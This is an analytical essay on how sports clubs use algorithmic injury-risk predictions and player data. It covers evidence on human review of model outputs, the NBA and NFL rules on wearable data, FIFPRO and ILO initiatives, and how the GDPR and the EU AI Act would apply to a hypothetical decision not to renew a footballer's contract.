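Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that experiments support the kind of oversight it plans. The public would then review and approve the justification. Clubs don't answer to voters, so the players' representatives are the obvious candidates to do this instead. The first step could stay the same, with a club asking a vendor for an experiment with physiotherapists just as it asks for an accuracy figure.

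### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's output, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool*. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think about the case first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which users rated these designs less favourably than designs that required less effort. If a club lets its staff choose the dashboard they find most pleasant, they may therefore choose the one that makes them least careful.

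Recording a reviewer's first opinion also lets the club measure how the model's advice changes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physiotherapist judges 100 old cases alone and then again with the model's output. The model is wrong in 30 cases. She had 20 of these right at first, but switches to the wrong answer in 8. In the other 70 cases, the model is right. She was wrong in 25 of these at first and corrects 15. Her accuracy rises from 65% to 72%, slightly above the model's 70%. Without her first answers, the club would see only the 72% and wouldn't know that she could improve by keeping the 8 correct answers she gave up.

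The evidence for showing reviewers a model's uncertainty is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing people the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference to how well they performed with it. A physiotherapist should still see that a red flag means a 16% risk, because otherwise he can't explain it to the player. But seeing the number probably won't make him much better at spotting wrong flags.

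Explanations may work better when people can find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers used in the Vaccaro study. Typically, participants judged about 30 cases in one session without practice, and never learned the correct answers. Only 10 papers included feedback on outcomes. When people got explanations without feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

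None of the studies varied the feedback within an experiment, so some other feature of the studies that gave feedback may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. They also note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. Baseball umpires should therefore find it easier to learn than physiotherapists, who can't tell whether resting a player prevented an injury. Physiotherapists could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes.

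The explanation's content also matters. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. A physiotherapist can easily check "Two hamstring injuries since March" against the medical file, and reject the score if one of the injuries belongs to another player. A list of 39 weighted features is hard to check and may only make the score look more scientific.

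No comparable evidence yet supports giving reviewers independent information, although the idea makes sense. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started the debate about experts and formulas in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a physiotherapist who knows that a player has a stomach bug has good reason to override a model that lacks this information. But people are too quick to see such exceptions. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed that they were better than AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, whereas Grove and colleagues found that experts were at a greater disadvantage to formulas when they used interviews. A club could allow overrides based on facts that the model lacks and someone else can check,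 and be much more sceptical of overrides based on a player's attitude.

Another way to draw on both the person and the model is to give them different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the task in advance. The combinations did slightly better than either the person or the model alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could be chance. Rugby already divides the task this way, with the mouthguard measuring the impact and the doctor examining the player.

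The effect of letting reviewers override a model without penalty is also untested, but the incentives show why it could matter. If 16% of red flags are followed by an injury and a doctor overrides 12 flags at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those players gets injured, and the injury will look like her mistake. If she accepts every flag, nobody will count the healthy players she keeps out of training. In the interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A written promise not to punish overrides made for a recorded reason would remove some of the pressure, although a doctor whose contract ends soon may not believe it.

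The freedom to override a model also lets reviewers act on their own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the fair model partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. They therefore propose that organisations review overrides for bias, but did not test whether this works. Auditing only overrides could also backfire, because staff would learn to avoid questions by agreeing with the model. It would be better to examine a random sample of accepted outputs as well, including players the model did not flag, since errors of omission occur in those cases.

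Such an audit has to look at totals as well as individual cases. In the Washington experiment, every recommended candidate was qualified, so an auditor who read the files one by one would have found nothing wrong. The bias appeared only in how often each group was chosen. A club could count how often its scouts reject players from each league or age group before and after they start using a ranking. It would need to start counting before it buys the software to have a baseline.

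## Collective agreements that limit what clubs may do with player data

Careful human review of an automated prediction doesn't help a player if the club shouldn't be using the prediction for that decision at all. In American basketball and American football, players' unions have negotiated rules that keep data from wearable monitors out of contract talks, however accurate it is.

Both clubs and players can gain from such an agreement. A physiotherapist wants players to wear monitors because a tired player may need a lighter session, but a player who fears that the readings will lower his next contract would rather not wear one. If the club can credibly promise not to use the readings against him, he can wear the monitor without worrying. How credible the promise is depends on its wording and on whether anyone can find out if the club breaks it.

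### Using data and citing it

The NBA's contract with its players' union, *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2023), lets teams use data from wearables for player health, performance and tactics. In contract negotiations, trades, waivers (releases of players) and anything else outside those three areas, a team may neither take the data into account nor mention it. An arbitrator can fine a team up to $250,000 for a breach.

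The NFL's ban is narrower. Under Article 51, Section 14 of the NFL and NFLPA's *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, sensor data may not be "referenced or cited" by any club, player or agent in contract negotiations. The section does not stop a club from reading the data beforehand and lowering its offer because of it.

A general manager might see that a 30-year-old player's top speed in practice has dropped by 4% since the start of the season, and so offer him $1 million a year less than planned while telling his agent that money is tight. This would comply with the NFL's ban but violate the NBA's, though the general manager may be the only person who knows about the violation.

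A ban on citing data in contract negotiations is still useful because it stops a club from pressuring an agent with a chart the agent can't check, and honest people can easily obey it. A ban on considering data is harder to obey, because a general manager who attends a fitness meeting can't forget what he heard when he later negotiates a contract. The NBA lets team staff see the data for permitted purposes and doesn't exclude those who negotiate contracts.

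The NFL's ban also binds players, which can work against them. If a club has quietly lowered its offer because sensor data showed a player moving slowly in November, his agent is not allowed to point out that the sensor was faulty that month. Read literally, the ban even covers numbers that the public has seen. The NFL may share movement data from games with broadcasters, so a receiver's top speed might be shown on television, and his agent still could not mention it to a club.

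Neither ban covers the indirect effects of permitted uses. If a coach cuts a player's minutes all winter because his data shows signs of fatigue, the player scores less, and the team may offer him a lower salary because of his scoring. The data has then affected his pay, even though nobody considered it in the negotiation.

### Proving a breach

If a club cites sensor data to a player's agent, the agent is a witness. An email would prove it, and if there were only a phone call, an arbitrator could still decide whose account to believe.

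To prove that a club silently used a player's data, the union needs the club's internal records. The most useful would be the log of who opened the data and when, and the spreadsheet used to calculate the offer. If the spreadsheet has a column for a wearable metric, the case is easy to prove. If the log shows only that the general manager opened the player's page an hour before setting the offer, the club can reply, perhaps truthfully, that he was planning the next week's training.

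Statistics are little help in showing that a single team lowered its offers because of worrying readings. If offers to comparable players typically vary by 25% and a worrying reading lowers them by 5%, a reliable test needs roughly 16 × (25/5)² = 400 players with such readings and 400 without, but an NBA team has about 15 players on standard contracts. Even a league-wide analysis would have to separate the effect of the readings from lawful reasons for a low offer, since players with worrying readings have often missed games as well.

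The penalties are also too small to deter much. If a team saves $2 million a year on a four-year contract, the NBA's maximum fine is about 3% of the saving, so the team profits from breaking the rule even if the union catches it every time. The wearables clause doesn't provide compensation for the player either. A team's reputation may matter more than the fine, because an agent who catches a team breaking the rule will tell his other clients to refuse that team's monitors.

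The NFL's penalties may not apply to contract talks. A club that knowingly breaks the sensor rules faces a fine of up to $150,000 for a first offence and at least $250,000 for a second in the same league year. But these fines cover breaches of the rules on approving sensors and using them in practices, not citing the data in negotiations with an agent. The union would presumably have to file an ordinary grievance instead.

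Both bans would be easier to enforce if contract negotiators were not allowed to access the system that holds the data. The union could then treat a general manager's login as a breach, without having to prove that the data influenced his decisions.

### Who has to wear a device

The two agreements differ more on consent than on contract talks.

| | NBA | NFL |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in games | Prohibited until the league and the union agree on terms | The league may require them, to record performance and movement |
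| Devices in practice | Voluntary, and a player may stop at any time | Clubs may require approved devices |
| The player's position | Full access to his data | Owns his data, but may not use it commercially |
| Others with access | Team staff, for permitted purposes | Club staff; league and union see aggregated data |
| Who can complain | The union | The union, the league, a club or a player involved, about sensors in practices |

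Before an NBA team asks a player to wear a device, it must explain to him in writing what the device measures, what each measurement means and how he benefits. It doesn't have to explain the risks or which models will use the data. A player whose place is insecure, such as one on a ten-day contract, may not feel free to refuse, as is also the case with rugby's mouthguards.

NFL players have less choice about sensors during practices, but more protection elsewhere. A club needs the union's advance approval to collect sensor data outside games and practices, for instance in a sleep study. A player owns his data, but he can't sell it, and club staff can see it. The agreement's section on sensors doesn't expressly give him a right to see the data, though it would be odd to own it without that right.

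In both leagues, a joint committee of three members from each side approves devices. Members may not have a financial interest in a company that makes such devices, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The NBA's committee considers whether a device could harm anyone and whether its measurements are valid. NBA teams may use only the metrics that jointly hired experts have marked "Pass". The NFL's committee also considers accuracy and how easily someone could manipulate the data.

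These checks apply to the measurements used to make predictions. Even if a monitor measures a player's heart rate perfectly, a model that uses it to predict injury risk can still be useless. NBA teams may receive unprocessed data and use it in the approved categories, so a team can put valid readings into a model that nobody outside the team has tested. The NFL committee's duty to check "data outputs" for accuracy might extend to a vendor's readiness score, but probably not to a model that a club builds itself.

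With three votes on each side, a vote can deadlock. A deadlock over a new device favours cautious players, because a team can't introduce the device without approval. But the NFL's agreement waived approval for six brands that clubs already used in practices, pending the committee's review, so delay in reviewing those brands favours the clubs.

Baseball's clubs and players agreed in 2016 to make wearables voluntary. A club had to explain each device in writing and list the people who would see the data. Baseball's latest collective agreement expired on 1 December 2026, which gives both sides a chance to reconsider such rules.

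### The Digital Athlete

The NFL defines a sensor as a device "worn by an individual player", which excludes cameras. This matters because all 32 clubs now have access to an injury-prediction tool that also uses video.

The NFL's *Advancing Player Health and Safety with the Digital Athlete* describes a tool that combines video with data from training, practices and games. The tool runs millions of simulations using Amazon Web Services technology to identify when players are at the highest risk. Each club sees daily training volume and injury risk for its own team, along with league-wide trends and benchmarks. Coaches and training staff use this information to plan each player's training and recovery.

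Training volume data presumably comes largely from sensors. The ban applies to "data collected from Sensors", but a risk score is calculated by software, not collected, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a score based on both sensors and video. The table applies the two leagues' wording to contract talks about a linebacker.

| What the general manager does | NFL wording | NBA wording |
|---|---|---|
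| Tells the agent that practice sensors show a loss of speed | Breach | Breach |
| Tells the agent that the player's risk score has been high since October | Disputable | Probably a breach, because the team used wearable data to get the score |
| Tells the agent about a loss of speed measured from video | No breach | No breach |
| Lowers the offer because of the score and doesn't mention it | No breach | Probably a breach, but hard to prove |

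The union could argue that the ban would be worthless if it didn't also cover scores calculated from sensor readings. This argument is convincing when sensors contribute most of the score. But a club could avoid it by buying a score based on video alone. Software can estimate speed, acceleration and changes of direction from video, and the NFL's section lists all three among the things that sensors measure.

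Negotiators could close the gap by defining data according to what it describes. The footballers' union FIFPRO partly does this by defining tracking data to include a player's position and movements, whether they come from cameras or wearables. A stronger clause would cover any estimate of a player's future health, whatever data the club used to make it.

The NFL claims that the tool helps clubs keep players healthy, but gives no figures on how often high-risk players get injured or how many injuries clubs have prevented. Because every club has access, there is no comparison group, and a fall in injuries could also come from new rules, better helmets or luck. Clubs that use the portal heavily may differ from the others in other ways, such as having larger medical staffs. The league could have learned much more by giving 16 randomly chosen clubs access a year before the rest.

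The league also simulated 10,000 seasons of games with the tool to help design the Dynamic Kickoff, a new rule for restarting play. This use is much less troubling because the rule applies to everyone and no player's pay depends on his own score.

### American law on medical predictions

Federal law also limits what American employers may do with medical information. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer may require a medical examination after making a job offer if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take one. Examinations of current employees must be related to the job and necessary for the business, unless they are part of a voluntary health programme. The employer must keep the results in separate, confidential files. A sports club can easily show that fitness matters for the job, but it would find it harder to explain why the person negotiating a contract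 needs the medical file.

The act gives people much less protection from decisions based on predictions. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled against Ronald Shell, whom the railway company BNSF had refused to hire because it feared his obesity would lead to sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease. The court held that the act protects people whom an employer regards as having an impairment now, but not people whom it expects to develop one.

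On that reasoning, a club could pay a healthy player less because a model predicts a knee injury next year. His lawyer would do better to argue that the club already regarded his knee as damaged. That argument would often be plausible, because injury models tend to rely heavily on previous injuries.

Players have more protection against genetic predictions. Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, employers generally can't ask for genetic tests or family medical history, and they can't use either in decisions about hiring or pay. In 2005, the Chicago Bulls wanted Eddy Curry to take a DNA test for a heart condition before giving him a new contract. He refused, and the team traded him to New York. Today, the Bulls could have a doctor examine Curry's heart but couldn't ask for the DNA test. An American club that buys an injury model should therefore check that its inputs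 don't include a father's heart disease or a gene variant linked to weak tendons.

### Is past health a fair factor in price?

Under both American agreements, health can still affect a player's price. Prospects whom the NBA invites to its Draft Combine, a testing event before the draft, must provide their medical history and take medical tests, or they can't enter that year's draft. Teams may use the results to evaluate prospects, but only the teams with the first ten picks see those of the top-ranked player. A team that improperly discusses results with another team risks a fine of up to $1 million, four times the maximum for misusing wearable data.

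Clubs have a reasonable case for taking health into account. A club that has guaranteed a player's salary for four years must pay him in full even if he misses half the games. If it can't consider medical facts, it will rely on cruder signs such as age, and a healthy 33-year-old will get a lower offer because other players his age tend to have more injuries.

But a ban on basing pay on health may cost clubs less than it appears. In a hypothetical league of 82 games, half the players miss 10 games and half miss 20, on average. Teams pay $100,000 for every game they expect a player to play. With full information, they pay a sturdy player $7.2 million and a fragile one $6.2 million. If they can't tell the two apart, they pay each $6.7 million. Their total wage bill is the same, but the ban shifts $500,000 from each sturdy player to a fragile one.

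This is close to how the NBA works, because its players collectively receive an agreed share of the league's revenue. A single team can still suffer by signing several fragile players, but teams as a group lose little. The union is mainly deciding how to divide money among its members, as people do when they join an insurance pool, and it has a good claim to make that decision for them. European football has no such league-wide share, so a club that offers a fragile player less may keep the money.

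The clubs have a stronger case for using facts that a player can check, such as games missed or the results of an examination done for the contract. Their case is weak for predictions from data he provided for his own safety, because he will stop cooperating if doing so costs him money, and because a weekly injury score is a poor guide to a contract that runs for years.

A club could also pay a player a bonus for each game he appears in, which requires no prediction of his availability. But the player would then lose money when he is injured working for the club, and he would have a reason to play when he shouldn't. A modest bonus on top of a guaranteed salary would limit both problems.

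### Football's data rights and the pressure to share

Football has no worldwide ban like the NBA's. The law firm Withers notes in *The International Federation of Footballers' Unions (FIFPRO) has provided guidelines* (2025) that no international sports legislation governs the collection and use of players' data. It also warns that an algorithm with wrong parameters could penalise a player in a transfer or a contract renewal.

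In *Use of volumetric and biometric player data in professional football* (2020), FIFPRO called for players' direct agreement and collective safeguards before the industry uses AI with detailed body-tracking data. In a longer policy from the same year, it proposed limiting the use of player data to performance and wellbeing, technology for matches, and joint commercial activities, a list that does not include contract talks. The policy would also tie access to people's roles to avoid conflicts of interest.

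FIFPRO then developed a charter of individual rights with FIFA, football's world governing body. FIFPRO's *Charter of Player Data Rights launched for professional footballers* (2022) lists contract negotiations among the areas where technology can affect players. The charter sets out eight rights for players: to learn what data a club processes and why, get a copy, correct errors, have the data transferred elsewhere, withdraw consent, restrict processing, have data erased and complain to an authority.

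These rights would help a player whose file wrongly lists a teammate's hamstring injury. They do less for a player who wants to stop the club from using accurate data to lower his wages. His best option is the right to restrict processing, which FIFPRO extends to purposes that a player considers intrusive or detrimental to his rights. But FIFPRO calls the charter a starting point for collective agreements, and a player in a country with weak data protection law may have no way to enforce it.

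The World Players Association's *Player Data Protection Principles* (2021), for unions across sports, cites an existing right to protection in the "collection, storage and transfer of personal data". That phrase does not mention the use of data, which the NBA's union negotiated about.

In February 2025, FIFPRO took a more commercial approach and announced a data platform with Sports Data Labs. FIFPRO (2025) presents it as a way for players to "unlock new value with their data". According to Withers, players could store their data, decide who sees it, sell it and use it to show their worth in negotiations. Clubs might filter players by physical characteristics, and an index based on the data could raise or lower a player's market value.

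Voluntary sharing can put pressure on players who would prefer not to share. Suppose five players are expected to miss 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 matches, but their club knows only the average and assumes 6 for each. The healthiest player shows his data. The average for the other four is now 7, so the players with 4 and 6 gain by showing theirs too. That leaves an average of 9, and the player with 8 does the same. The club then knows that the player who stayed silent is the worst risk, although nobody forced him to disclose anything.

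The NFL also bars players from citing their own sensor data. The best argument for this rule is that it lets less fit players keep their data private without looking suspicious, although the fittest player loses a chance to prove how fit he is. FIFPRO could get a similar effect by limiting its platform to health, research and advertising, and barring players from using it in contract talks.

Several websites listed the defender Kalidou Koulibaly as 1.92 metres tall when he was 1.86. A shared platform would let a player correct such a mistake once for everybody, but any mistake he overlooked would reach every club. Withers, who gives this example, is therefore too optimistic in expecting the platform to make errors impossible.

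### What FIFA and the ILO agreed in 2026

In June 2026, FIFPRO gained a much better forum for negotiating binding rules. FIFA (2026) announced a memorandum with the union, which will remain in force until the end of 2031. Clubs, leagues and players will negotiate changes to the transfer regulations, and standards for health and safety at work, on a platform that FIFA chairs. In return, FIFPRO agreed to withdraw its legal proceedings against FIFA and not to start new ones outside football's own system. Neither FIFA nor FIFPRO (2026) mentioned player data or AI when explaining the deal.

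The platform's members could still agree on a ban, either by adding one to the transfer regulations or by treating injury scores as a workplace safety issue. FIFA and FIFPRO also plan to support collective agreements and standard player contracts in individual countries, and these could include a clause like the NBA's.

One of the reforms announced with the memorandum may affect the use of injury scores sooner. Clubs can no longer pressure players by forcing them to train in isolation. A club that wants to get rid of a player could claim it separated him from the squad because his injury risk was high. To challenge that claim, he would need to see his score and find out how the club treated teammates with similar scores.

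The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, also has guidelines for professional athletes, which were agreed by experts from governments, employers and unions on 6 March 2026. Human Resources Online's *ILO adopts first global guidelines on labour rights for professional athletes* (2026) lists the main subjects as collective bargaining, forced labour, child labour, discrimination, and health and safety. The list does not include data or AI. FIFPRO (2026), whose delegates took part, reports that participants raised both as new issues, which is not the same as agreeing on a rule.

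The guidelines are therefore most useful because they support collective bargaining, through which unions can negotiate data clauses themselves. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider approving them for dissemination in November 2026. Guidelines of this kind don't bind clubs even if the Governing Body approves them.

Delivery riders and other platform workers got more from the ILO that year. According to Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, the convention requires a written explanation and "appropriate human involvement" for certain decisions against a worker. It also lets workers see and correct their data. These provisions were controversial, partly because they arguably went beyond the ILO's mandate to set labour standards. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, but it shows that an international labour agreement can cover automated decisions.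 Athletes' unions could ask for the same terms.

According to *FIFPRO welcomes EU recognition of players' employment rights* (Gallagher, 2026), the European Commission drew on the ILO's work for its new sport strategy. The Commission recognises players as workers and confirms that sport has no general exemption from EU law. The strategy creates no new employment law, so a player in Europe who suspects that a score has lowered his offer must rely on the laws that already protect other employees.

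## European and British law applied to a contract renewal

European lawmakers did not write their data and AI laws with athletes in mind, so an invented example helps show what those laws require. A women's football club in the European Union employs a defender whose contract ends on 30 June 2028. In January 2028 the club buys a newly released model that estimates how likely a player is to miss at least 30 league matches through injury over the next three seasons. The vendor sells it for squad planning and contract decisions. The defender had a knee operation in 2025, and the model estimates her risk at 62%. In March the sporting director, who rarely departs from the model, tells her that the club won't renew her contract.

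A club can usually let a contract expire because it prefers another defender. This dispute is about how the club decided, and what the player can do if its method was unlawful.

### Health data and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives special protection to health data, which includes information about the risk of disease as well as past illness. Dom White, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warns that player recruitment may involve such data when clubs use injury histories or predictive models. The defender's score is almost certainly health data, because it draws on her operation and describes her future health. It would probably still be health data if the vendor used only public records of missed matches, because the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that data can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive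 fact only indirectly.

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. Mateša (2026), in *Some Civil Aspects of AI in Sport*, names explicit consent, medical necessity and substantial public interest as the typical exceptions in sport. Consent is a weak basis for an employer because it has to be freely given, and a player can rarely refuse her club. The defender could also withdraw her consent at any time, and the club would then have to stop using her data.

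Medical necessity is more promising, because the GDPR allows the use of health data to assess whether an employee is fit for work. But a professional bound by secrecy has to be responsible for the data, and the sporting director isn't one. The club doctor could examine the knee and report that the defender is fit to play, without giving the director a score. It is hard to see a substantial public interest in a football club's squad planning.

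The law also bars the club from reusing her injury history and training data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. If it collected them to keep her healthy, using them to decide to let her go is hard to reconcile with that purpose. The objection would be weaker if the club had announced in advance that it would use medical data in contract decisions, but it would still need an exception for health data. These may be her best arguments, because they apply even if the director thought carefully before he decided.

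### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a job at the end of a contract is clearly significant. The club would reply that a person made the decision, since the director could have ignored the 62% figure.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and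 SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

This reasoning fits the defender's case well, because a vendor calculates a probability from personal data and the club relies on it to refuse a contract. SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, however, whereas a sports vendor may work purely on the club's instructions. In that case the club is legally responsible for both the scoring and the refusal, so it is even less able to blame someone else.

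If the score counts as an automated decision, the club will struggle to justify it. Such decisions are normally allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on health data, the GDPR accepts only explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The defender's consent is doubtful for the reasons above, and no legislature is likely to have passed such a law for football contracts.

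The defender would still have to show that the sporting director drew strongly on the score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the dispute had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Suppose the director decided 20 renewals across the club's teams that spring. He refused 7 of the 8 players whom the model rated high-risk (88%) and 3 of the other 12 (25%). The difference is suspicious, but high-risk players are probably older and have missed more matches, so he might have refused some of them anyway. Notes he made on the players before he saw the scores would help the club if they matched his decisions, and would help the defender if they showed that he had planned to keep her.

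Winning this argument doesn't guarantee her a contract. When an automated decision is lawful, Article 22 generally gives a person the right to obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. When it is unlawful, the club has to stop relying on it. In both cases, a second decision-maker who looks at the knee, the matches and the wage bill may reach the same result.

### What the defender can find out

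A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

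For the defender, a useful explanation might be that her score would have been 44% instead of 62% without the 2025 operation. She might then notice that one of the two operations listed in the file was a teammate's. If the vendor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the contested information must go to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

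An explanation like this doesn't show that the model is any good. She would also want to know how well calibrated it is and whether the vendor had tested it on women. The ruling concerns how the company used the customer's data, so it gives her no clear right to those test results.

The right to an explanation of the logic is also tied to automated decisions. If the director really made up his own mind, she can still request a copy of her data, including the score, but the club could argue that it doesn't have to explain how the model works. The club has a month to answer her request and can extend this by two more if the request is complex. If she asks on 1 April, the answer may not arrive until 1 July, the day after her contract ends.

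### Changes under negotiation

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. EDRi argues that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

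EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from March, reports that an early draft of the national governments' position appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed on a final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

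The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would hurt the defender less than a warehouse worker with a productivity score, because it leaves the separate restriction on health data in place. She could be hurt more by another part of the proposal, which would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A club might argue that a player who asks for her score to prepare a contract dispute is abusing her right of access. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

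### Is the model high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act permits most uses of AI but sets strict requirements for those it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses. Point 4 of the annex covers employment, including systems intended for recruitment, for decisions about promotion, termination or the terms of work, for allocating tasks based on personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating performance.

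The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official reading. It contains dozens of examples, from airline pilots to online tutors, but none about athletes or clubs. Its definition of a worker still covers the defender, because it includes anyone who performs services for a time under another's direction in return for pay. The Commission took this definition from case law on the free movement of workers, and the Court of Justice applied the free-movement rules to a footballer, Jean-Marc Bosman, in 1995. The guidelines also cover many self-employed people, so a referee who works match by match would probably be covered too.

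The guidelines treat the non-renewal of a fixed-term contract as a termination if the decision is "AI driven". The Commission supports this with a 2024 ruling on fixed-term workers' right to be given reasons. In that case the employer ended a contract early rather than letting it expire, so a club could challenge the comparison. But the Act also covers decisions on the terms of work and systems that evaluate performance, and its purpose is to protect people's livelihoods. A court that excluded non-renewal would leave out the most common way for a footballer to lose her job.

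The model remains in the high-risk class even with the director involved. According to the Commission, the employment entry covers cases in which a person formally decides but relies significantly on the output. A vendor can't avoid this classification by requiring human approval in the manual.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The vendor decides whether its own system qualifies, so it has an incentive to read the exemption broadly. In the Commission's example, software that only reminds a manager that a contract is about to expire is exempt. Software that scores or ranks a person does more than a narrow procedural task, and if it evaluates an individual case, it also does more than prepare for an assessment.

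The vendor couldn't rely on the exemption in any case, because it never applies to profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her health or performance at work. An injury score is profiling because it uses a player's data to predict whether she will get injured. Sorting players by age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

The Act classifies AI by use, not by industry, so two clubs could use similar software and only one of them would have a high-risk system. Mayolo, Blashinsky and colleagues (2026) write in *Building smarter surveillance* that a private club's injury-risk monitoring "may not meet the threshold" for the high-risk class, because the Act targets employment, education and essential services. That is often right for the young athletes they were writing about, most of whom have no employer, but wrong for the defender, whose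 club employs her and uses the model to decide whether she stays. Mateša's description of sport as a whole as a high-risk environment is too broad.

Whether the model is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the vendor defines it. If the vendor had sold the model only for planning medical care, it might not have been high-risk when the club bought it. But under Article 25 of the Act, a buyer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the vendor's duties. A club that used a medical dashboard in its contract talks would then need technical documentation and a risk management system for software it hadn't built, which few clubs could produce.

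None of this is settled. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the drafts ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt final versions by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). An example about a footballer in the final guidelines would help both clubs and players' unions.

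### What changes on 2 December 2027

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. As of October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number, so a vendor may have to decide how accurate a three-season injury forecast needs to be.

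If the club had refused to renew the defender's contract in March 2027, she would have had to rely on the GDPR and national employment law. The date of the software also matters, because for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act's duties begin only after a significant change in design. A club that bought its model in 2027 could therefore use it for years with fewer obligations than a club that bought one in 2028. Vendors who retrain their models every summer may lose this advantage, but it is debatable whether retraining alone is a change in design.

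The rules apply in full to the defender's club, which bought a new model in January 2028. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the model so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the model's limits, interpret its output and disregard that output. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard given the experiments on human reviewers.

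Article 26 requires the club, as the organisation that uses the model, to follow the vendor's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is difficult in football because the doctor who understands the player's knee has no authority over contracts, and the sporting director who does may not know what calibration is. The club could solve this by requiring the doctor's written opinion on her fitness before the director decides.

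The club also has to check that the data it feeds in is relevant, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell the players and their representatives before it starts using the model. It has to tell the defender that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about her. The Act requires the club to inform the players but not to negotiate with them, so they can't use the Act to veto the model. But the Act allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection, and a union that knows about the model can ask for it.

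Another safeguard is an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. According to Mateša's detailed account, it applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain credit and insurance systems, although she also describes it more broadly as mandatory for organisations that use high-risk AI. An ordinary private club wouldn't have to carry one out, but it would normally need the separate data protection assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

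Article 86 gives the defender a right to a clear explanation of the model's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right fills a gap in the GDPR because it applies even when the decision isn't solely automated. If the club replies that the director made the decision himself after seeing the score, it still has to explain what the score contributed. The explanation must cover the whole decision, so it could include her wages and form as well as her knee. But the article sets no deadline, and she needs an answer before the summer transfer window closes.

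### The same decision in England

If the club were English, the AI Act would not apply to its decision. Britain has no equivalent law, but it has its own version of the GDPR, which it amended through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| When is a decision solely automated? | When no person really makes it, or when someone draws strongly on a score | When there is no meaningful human involvement |
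| Automated decisions without health data | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Automated decisions based on health data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Restricted in much the same way |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

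The UK Parliament loosened the rules mainly for decisions that don't involve sensitive data. A British club could therefore automate a decision based on passing statistics more easily than a club in the EU, but the change makes little difference if the decision is based on health data, such as a record of a knee operation.

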